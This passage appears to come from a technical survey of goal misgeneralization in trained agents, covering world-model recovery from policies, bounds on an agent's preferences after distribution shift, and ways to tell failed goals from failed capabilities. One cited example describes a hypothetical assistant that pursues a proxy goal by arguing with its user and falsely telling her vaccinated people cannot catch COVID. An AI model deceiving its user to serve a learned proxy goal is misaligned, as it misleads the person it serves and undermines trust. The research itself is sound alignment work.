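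The observer again looks for the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action a now and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or take action b now and then open it more than k times. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. The chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so a capable agent switches to action a at k = 7. The observer therefore estimates the door's chance of opening as 7/10.

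Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the reconstructed probabilities was still low, and it fell at the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The theorem does need goals with several steps, since they prove that even a perfect policy reveals nothing about these probabilities if the agent only aims at the next state.

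*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random. The proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. With the same door, a capable agent prefers three openings in a row (probability 0.343) to a single failure (0.3), but prefers a single failure to four openings in a row (0.24). These two choices imply that the door opens with probability between about 0.68 and 0.72. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than the original bound.

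The result also holds if the agent can't observe everything. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, the theorem implies that a capable agent's policy contains the probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the probabilities.

Doing many tasks in one environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many environments. Richens and colleagues explain that next-state probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent could therefore learn to reach any object on request in the original two-ended levels without learning whether the coin follows the wall. That knowledge would matter only if someone moved the coin or the wall.

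They also compare their result with planning, which works out a policy from a model and a goal, and *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a goal from a policy and a model. Their method works out a model from a policy and a goal. Designers who suspect goal misgeneralization may have only the policy, not the goal or the model.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is not actually capable, someone can construct a false model of the environment under which its policy looks capable. A model recovered from the agent's behaviour might therefore just be a rationalisation of that behaviour. Similarly, an observer who assumed that the wall-follower wanted the coin could explain all its choices by concluding that it expects coins to be beside walls.

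### Predicting a preference after a shift

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent behaves as if it has an internal causal model and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They don't require the agent to do well after the shift. The observer can't see the model, and the model needs to be correct in only one respect.

The agent is *grounded* in its training environment if, for every decision, its model gives the recorded variables the same probabilities as the real environment. These variables include the utility Y, scaled from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues suggest that grounding may be a reasonable assumption for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. Grounding doesn't directly constrain the model's predictions in other environments.

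After a shift σ, the agent compares its options. The *preference gap* between decision d and decision d′ is

Δ(d over d′) = E[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E[Y | do(σ, d′), c]

Both expectations come from the agent's own model, and c is whatever the agent observes before deciding. A positive gap means the agent prefers d. The observer calculates the lowest possible gap across all grounded models. If it is above 0, the observer can rule out d′.

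Theorem 1 covers shifts that fix some variables Z at a value z. For each decision d, the observer needs three numbers from the training data: g_d, the probability that c and z occur together; m_d, the average utility in those cases; and h_d, the probability that Z has some value other than z. The observer can rule out d′ exactly when there is some other decision d for which

m_d g_d / (g_d + h_d) > (m_d′ g_d′ + h_d′) / (g_d′ + h_d′)

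The subscripts show which decision produced the data. The left side is the lowest expected utility d could have after the shift, and the right side is the highest d′ could have. The data show how each decision turned out in cases where Z already had the value z. For all other cases, the theorem assumes the worst outcome for d and the best for d′, as in the simplest bounds on a treatment effect.

The condition is exact. Whenever it fails, there is a grounded model that prefers d and another that prefers d′.

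If the agent observes nothing before deciding and the utility is either 0 or 1, the condition reduces to

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d′(z, Y = 0) > 1

Neither probability can be greater than the share of training cases in which Z had the value z. If the decision doesn't influence Z, an observer can therefore rule something out only if z occurred in more than half of the training cases.

### The medical example in detail

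Bellot and colleagues' example of a medical AI system shows how the bounds work. In deployment, all of the system's patients take a drug that sets blood pressure to a fixed level. There are five equally common types of patient. The table gives each type's outcomes under treatment 0 and treatment 1, in that order, where 1 means the patient does well. Blood pressure is 1 if it is already at the level the drug produces.

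| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

A grounded system could have either model. The two are the same for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change. They differ for the other three types, and the training data don't show how those patients would respond if their blood pressure were changed. Treatment 1 is better by 0.6 under the first model, and treatment 0 is better by 0.4 under the second.

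The theorem gives the full range of possible gaps between the two treatments. Of all patients, 40% have the drug's blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, and 20% have it and do badly on treatment 0, so the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Similarly, 20% have this blood pressure and do well on treatment 0, and none have it and do badly on treatment 1, so the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

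The system might prefer treatment 1 by as much as 0.8 or treatment 0 by as much as 0.4. Only 40% of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure, so a larger sample would not have settled the question.

Bellot and colleagues repeat the calculation under other assumptions. A value of −1 means the data give no information, because the utility lies between 0 and 1.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap for treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap for treatment 0 over 1 |
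|---|---|---|
| Grounded system, known utility, drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Same, but the model's probabilities can be off by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Grounded system with a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded system with an unknown proxy | −1 | −1 |
| Known utility, but blood pressure changes in an unspecified way | −1 | −1 |

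The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the system learns that the mechanism for some variable has changed, but not how, then no amount of data on its past behaviour rules out any decision. So after a vague warning such as "patients here are different", we cannot predict the system's choice even if we know its utility.

More information about the new environment can narrow the range. Suppose the observer and the system both know that 90% of the new patients have the relevant blood pressure, but don't know why. For patients with that blood pressure, the lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is then −0.55, while the lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 is still −1. Data from several environments in which the system is grounded can also narrow the range.

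### When the agent has a proxy goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects that results on predicting agents take the utility as given and fixed, although an agent may adopt a goal that matches the training objective only during training. Bellot and colleagues' main theorems do make this assumption, but the third row of the table comes from their attempt to relax it. There the system maximises its own measure of a patient's health, Y*, instead of the recorded outcome Y. The observer can't see Y*, but assumes that when Y = 1, Y* is also 1 at least 90% of the time, for every treatment and blood pressure.

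The lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. Of this drop, 0.04 comes from the good outcomes that the proxy may count as bad, and 0.2 comes from the patients who did badly on treatment 0. The assumption doesn't limit how often the proxy counts a bad outcome as good, so the observer can no longer use these patients as evidence against treatment 0.

This makes the relaxation weaker than it may appear. With α as the minimum rate of agreement, the lowest gap for d over d′ becomes

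α P_d(z, Y = 1) − 1

This can never be positive, because α and the probability are both at most 1. Under this assumption, an observer can find that some preferences are too strong to be possible, but can never rule out a decision, even with perfect agreement on good outcomes.

To rule out decisions, the observer would also have to assume that the proxy agrees with most bad outcomes. If it agreed with at least 90% of both, the same reasoning would give a lowest gap of

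0.9 × (P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d′(z, Y = 0)) − 1

In the medical example the bound is −0.46 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, but with other data it could be positive. The observer doesn't have to assume that the proxy and the outcome still agree after the shift, because the bound allows for disagreement in cases the training data don't cover.

### What a positive bound would license

Suppose instead that 90% of the training patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Of all patients, 80% had that blood pressure and did well on treatment 1, and 60% had it and did badly on treatment 0. Treatment 1's advantage would be at least 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, so every grounded system that maximises the recorded outcome would choose treatment 1, whatever its internal design. If treatment 0 were the dangerous one, this would be a safety guarantee that didn't require testing the system on patients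 taking the drug.

Treatment 1 would also be the better choice in the true environment, because that environment is one of the models that fit the data. Even with a proxy that agreed with 90% of good and bad outcomes, the lowest gap would be 0.26. If the system detects only differences in expected utility above some threshold λ, the gap must exceed λ instead of 0.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The system must act consistently on a single causal model and be aware of the exact shift. Its model must also match reality for every decision, including ones it would normally avoid. The observer also needs data on all of these decisions, which may be available if the system explored before settling on a policy. A policy that memorised its training levels, like the broken policy, may not act on any such model.

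These bounds give no information about the original agents in the two-ended level. Training never separates the coin and the wall, so the lowest gap for either end on a separated level is −1. This holds even if the designers record the coin reward, because a grounded agent could have a model in which the wall determines the reward. On the training levels, the wall-follower's proxy agrees with the coin reward in every case, good and bad, so the proxy would pass even the stricter test for proxies. The theorem doesn't determine which end the wall-follower would choose on separated levels.

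Adding separated levels to training is not enough by itself. Suppose a quarter of the training levels have the coin on the left and the wall on the right, and running left always earns the reward there. When someone sets up this arrangement by hand, the lowest possible advantage of running left is still 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. This is because the theorem allows for hidden causes that influence both the arrangement and the reward, so levels arranged by hand might work differently.

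Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about where hidden causes can occur tighten the bounds. Here the designers place each object by a separate coin toss and know that nothing else affects the reward. If the agent's model also includes these facts, the gap is exactly 1, and any agent that maximises the coin reward will run left.

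## Telling a failed goal from a failed capability

When a policy gets too little reward in deployment, its designers can't repair it until they know whether its goal or its capability failed. This distinction is older than the term "goal misgeneralization". Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in 2018 Christiano separated *benign* generalization failures, where an agent stops acting capably in a new situation, from *malign* ones, where it acts capably toward an unintended objective. With a causal model, designers can look for the difference in four places: the mechanism that changed, the rewards that fit the behaviour, the agent's beliefs about its environment, and a variable that represents its goal.

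### Where the selection node points

In most of the standard examples, agents kept their skills when researchers moved the coin or the cheese, and lost them when researchers flipped the view or changed the contrast. This pattern suggests that a selection node at the object that carries the reward indicates a goal failure, and that one at the dynamics or the agent's view indicates a capability failure.

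Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) analyse CoinRun in the tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, using a graph with *mechanism nodes*, which represent the rules behind the variables: how coin positions arise, how the reward works and how the agent chooses. Moving the coin is an intervention on the node for coin positions. They attribute the agent's failure to an *unfaithful* training distribution, in which a causal arrow exists without the statistical dependence that normally comes with it. A learner can't recover the causal graph from such data and so, by the theorem of Richens and Everitt, can't adapt to every change.

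This explains how training could go wrong in the two-ended level, but it applies equally to all three policies, which trained on the same levels. The coin-follower still succeeds in deployment, without information about how the designers place coins. The wall-follower and the broken policy share one selection diagram, with S → C for the coin and S → L for the backgrounds, so the designers can't tell from the position of S which of the two they trained.

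A more careful rule would also use the arrows into the agent's choice to check whether the shift affects that choice. The wall-follower's choice depends only on the wall, so the shift changes which choice earns the reward but not the choice itself. The broken policy has the path S → L → A, through which the new backgrounds disrupt its choice. Perhaps a failure is a capability failure when the shift causes it by changing the agent's choice, and a goal failure when the shift changes only which choice earns the reward.

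Three cases from earlier sections break this rule. The agent that followed the anti-expert has the path S → B → A, through the bot's route, yet it is a standard example of goal misgeneralization. The lamp-follower's path, S → lamp → A, has the same shape as the broken policy's, yet it runs to the lamp every time. The shift does not affect the blind wall-follower's choices at all, yet Shah and colleagues' definition classifies its failure as one of capability. The lamp-follower responds to the changed variable in a regular way, while the broken policy responds arbitrarily, but an arrow shows only that some dependence exists.

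### Low regret for the wrong reward

Regret measures how the policy behaves as well as what changed around it. In deployment, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Regret for the coin reward | Regret for the wall reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-follower | 0 | 1/2 |
| Wall-follower | 1/2 | 0 |
| Broken policy | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In a goal failure, the agent would have high regret for the intended reward but low regret for some other reward, whereas in a capability failure it would have high regret for both.

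*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states this criterion formally and adds two definitions. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two utility functions if they have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. A second utility *substantially diverges* from the first if, after some change, every policy that maximises the second does very badly on the first. The coin and wall rewards meet both conditions. The paper proves that if a second utility meets both conditions, and a training method might output any agent that is optimal in training, then the method might output an agent that pursues the second utility after a shift. The proof does not show how likely this is.

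The criterion has a serious gap, because "some other reward" can be any reward at all. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines, for any policy, a reward that gives 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. Suppose the broken policy responds to each new background in a fixed but arbitrary way. Its regret is 0 for the reward tailored to those responses and 1/2 for the coin reward, so it meets the criterion for a failed goal. A policy that acts at random also meets the criterion, because every policy is optimal for a reward that is always 0. Requiring substantial divergence would exclude the always-zero reward, which the coin-follower also maximises, but not the tailored reward.

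Analysts therefore have to restrict the class of rewards, and each way of doing so has a cost.

The agent and device mixtures that Langosco and colleagues use limit the influence of tailored rewards by weighting candidate rewards by their plausibility. With only the coin and wall rewards as candidates, the wall-follower's choices were 8 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. Suppose we add the 16 tailored rewards, one for each way of choosing on the four arrangements, and weight all 18 equally. The wall reward and one tailored reward both predict the wall-follower's choices, so those choices have probability 2/18 under the agent mixture and 1/16 under the device mixture, and the factor falls to about 1.8. A pattern that fits neither the coin nor the wall has probability 1/18 under the agent mixture and 1/16 under the device mixture, so the broken policy is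 still classified as a device, but only narrowly. The classification therefore depends on giving tailored rewards a low weight, which the data can't determine.

Shah and colleagues require that the policy achieve a near-optimal score on some "non-trivial task". This excludes a reward for doing whatever the policy already does, but they don't define "non-trivial". The judgement is easy for the two-ended level. It would be harder for a robot that always repeats one demonstrated movement, since that could arguably be called either a task or a habit.

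A formal condition could also filter out trivial rewards. Richens and Everitt assume that no single policy is best in every environment, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls *domain dependence*. A tailored reward fails this condition because the same policy is always best for it. But the coin and wall rewards also fail it in the two-ended level, where the agent sees both objects, so the filter would remove the intended goal and the proxy too.

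Naming the proxy in advance, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their maze experiments, avoids all of these problems but covers only proxies that someone has thought of. Under any of these restrictions, two analysts who agree about everything a policy does can still disagree about whether its goal failed, because they allow different rewards as candidate goals.

### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

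Even a well-chosen class of rewards leaves another ambiguity. One agent wants to reach the wall, while another wants the coin but believes the coin is always at the wall, as it was in training. Both run to the wall on every level. Here "wants" and "believes" are shorthand for two parts of a model that predicts the agent's choices. It seems natural to call the first a goal failure and the second a capability failure, since the second agent is only mistaken about its environment.

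*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* allows for this difference by separating the agent's *subjective model* of its environment from the true one. In one of its examples, a football referee thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, though they are in fact always right. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. He is trying to make the correct call, but his model of the situation is false. A spectator who saw only that decision could not tell whether he had made an honest mistake or wanted the other team to win.

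Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the spectator's problem is general. They treat a policy as the output of a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a way of behaving, with all its skills, errors and biases. An observer knows the policy and wants to recover both the planner and the reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, and the proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always return that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. At least four kinds of explanation fit the wall-follower:

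| Reward | Planner | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the wall | Chooses the end that pays most | The goal |
| Reach the coin | Chooses the end that pays most, but assumes the coin is at the wall | A belief |
| Reach the end without the wall | Chooses the end that pays least | The planning |
| Any reward | Runs to the wall regardless | There is no goal to fail |

Watching the agent on more levels does not help, because each pair of planner and reward reproduces the whole policy, including its choices when the coin and the wall are apart. If observers could assume the agent was optimal, watching it in more environments would narrow down its reward. Without that assumption, the planner can account for any new observation.

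Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to tell a failed goal from a failed capability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Starting from the policy, a few short instructions are enough to build a planner that ignores its reward, or a reward for doing whatever the policy does. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair that fits the policy can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that hates coins and chooses the actions that serve its goal worst. The realistic pair is probably longer, because for a person it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they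 will pay for wine.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that observers need normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply these. The paper is about human preferences, but its theorem covers any policy.

### Assumptions and evidence that could separate them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated how little an observer has to assume to infer a person's reward from their behaviour. Assuming that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks isn't enough, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, or that the observer knows the person's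 reward on some of the tasks. Each of these additions avoids the impossibility result.

Researchers tested whether a neural network could learn how an agent plans and so help infer the agent's rewards. They used simulated agents that moved around a grid and had known biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning an agent's way of planning could infer its rewards better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the inferences far more than the learning improved them.

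Neither added assumption helps much with the wall-follower. Assuming that the agent is close to optimal in deployment favours the wall reward, because an agent seeking the coin would be missing it on half the levels. But this settles the question only by ruling out large mistakes in advance. Knowing the agent's reward on some tasks would help, but the designers know only the reward they trained with, not whether the agent adopted it.

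Errors can also be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so an observer learns nothing about those rewards from the choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist can infer which reward is larger.

With a trained policy, designers can also do things that observers of people usually can't. They can let it act on feedback, train it a little more, or look inside it. The table gives the results one would expect for three agents that all run to the wall:

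| Evidence | Wants the wall | Wants the coin, expects it at the wall | Wants the wall, cannot register coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game continues after the agent finds no coin at the wall | Stays there | Runs to the other end | Stays there |
| Brief training on levels with the coin and the wall apart | Learns to run to the coin | Learns to run to the coin | Does not learn |
| Internal estimate of the coin's position | Correct or absent | Wrong, at the wall | Absent |

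The two agents respond differently to feedback, even though their behaviour on single levels could not distinguish them. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables when Alice wanted to see friends. If its only problem were not knowing about the pandemic, it would switch when she asked for a video call. In their dialogue, it instead argues with her and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't get COVID. It already knows she would prefer a video call, but its goal is to schedule meetings in restaurants.

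However, ignoring feedback is weaker evidence of a failed goal than this suggests. The agent that kept following the anti-expert despite its penalties may have had the goal of following its partner, or it may have failed to learn what penalties imply about a partner. Either would produce the same behaviour.

Brief retraining identifies the agent that cannot register coins, but it doesn't separate the other two, because both learn quickly. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent with the false belief has therefore misgeneralized its goal, just like the one that wants the wall. Classifying false beliefs as capability failures requires a different definition.

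*Internal features* could settle the question more directly. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money, and call because she calculates from the cards that her chance of winning is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because she calculates from his behaviour that her chance is below one half. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. The procedure she uses to decide would distinguish them.

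This works for Alice because the program's variables have readable names, though as the paper points out, the names must describe the variables accurately. A neural network has no such names. Researchers would need to find an internal estimate of the coin's position and confirm, by changing it, that the policy uses it to choose an end. The maze researchers did something similar with the cheese, but they showed only that the policy uses the cheese's position, which is compatible with wanting the cheese and with using it as a landmark.

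### The learned goal as a variable

The graph could include separate variables for the agent's goal and its beliefs, since the fault may lie in either. Some agents have roughly this structure. Ngo and colleagues discuss PlaNet, which has separate learned models for estimating the current state, predicting the next state and predicting the reward. It proposes action sequences, uses its models to predict where each would lead and how much reward it would bring, and refines its proposals accordingly. If the reward model has learned to recognise desirable outcomes reliably, those outcomes are the agent's goals. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far a policy consisting of a single network plans toward goals of its own.

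In the two-ended level, let the *belief* be where the agent places the coin and the wall, and let the *goal* be the object it aims for. The equation for the choice is then: run to the end where the belief places the object named by the goal. The designers can now ask what would happen if they set either variable by intervention, leaving everything else unchanged. The three agents that run to the wall respond differently:

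| Agent | Reward now | With its goal set to the coin | With its beliefs corrected | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the wall | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Wants the coin, expects it at the wall | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants the wall, cannot register coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In causal terms, a failure is a goal failure if setting the goal would repair it, and a capability failure if correcting the beliefs would repair it. The existing definitions disagreed about the blind wall-follower because it has both faults, and repairing either one alone achieves nothing, as the last row shows.

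The graph can also show where the goal comes from. In Carey and colleagues' mechanism graphs, an arrow from a mechanism to the policy means that some change to that mechanism would have changed the policy. The training reward has such an arrow, since rewarding the agent for reaching the opposite end would have produced different behaviour. But replacing the coin rule with the wall rule would have left every training score unchanged, so the same learner with the same random seed would have learned the same policy. The training reward therefore influences the goal but does not determine whether it is the coin or the wall.

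The most basic assumption behind the two added variables is that the policy has a goal. The table has no row for the broken policy because no object explains its choices. Giving it the goal "none" would require a criterion for having a goal, which again raises the problem of deciding which rewards to admit.

Another assumption is that someone could change an agent's goal without changing its beliefs. PlaNet's separate models make this plausible, but a single network may not allow it. The CoinRun agents had an actor and a critic with different proxies, so even the value of the goal variable is unclear. Separate components don't guarantee a clean division either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate which ones they can reach. Better estimates reduce both kinds of failure, because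 judging a target requires knowing how to reach it, and an agent that judges well also rejects more bad targets. The goal/capability split describes these agents' behaviour sensibly, but it doesn't correspond to two separate parts of the system.

The goal variable also needs to keep its value when the environment changes. On this model, following the wall was the policy's goal throughout training, and deployment only exposed it. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so for them the policy has both goals in training and only the wall-following goal in deployment, and there is no single objective to put in the graph. The two accounts predict the same behaviour but differ on whether the policy had a fixed goal to find before deployment. If it did, inspecting the network could in principle have revealed that goal while the training scores were still perfect.

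### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, argues that a failed goal and a failed capability are often hard to tell apart in real systems. Her example is an image classifier that learned to call tumours malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture. It detects rulers very well but detects cancer badly on more varied images, so one can describe it as having the wrong goal or as lacking the skill. She adds that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose wrong goal shows up as poor performance. She also suggests that it may be a mistake to separate systems that have really learned a wrong goal from those that only behave as if they had, since a sufficiently capable system of either kind is misaligned in effect.

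Her point about deployment depends on the developers' test images. If those images had the same rulers as the training images, the classifier would pass, just as the wall-follower earns full reward on every level where the coin is at the wall.

Other researchers classify these failures differently. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, lists "goal formation" as one of four capabilities, alongside understanding the situation, keeping to a goal and checking the result. Under this classification, replacing an assigned objective with a simpler proxy is a capability failure. The failure can happen at any level of a task, so a model might have the right overall goal and the wrong goal for one step. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which level each result refers to.

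The distinction matters most when someone has to choose a repair. Ngo and colleagues warn that a better predictor can make a goal failure worse, which a small numerical example can illustrate. An agent plans with a predictor and a scorer, and the coin is away from the wall in 90% of deployment levels. With a poor predictor, the agent reaches the end it aims for only 60% of the time and otherwise reaches the other one.

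| Scorer favours | Reward with the poor predictor | Reward with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The wall | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The agent that aims for the wall collects most of its coins by accident, and with the better predictor it stops hitting those coins. Designers who wrongly blamed its reward of 0.42 on a lack of skill would improve the predictor and lose three quarters of that reward.
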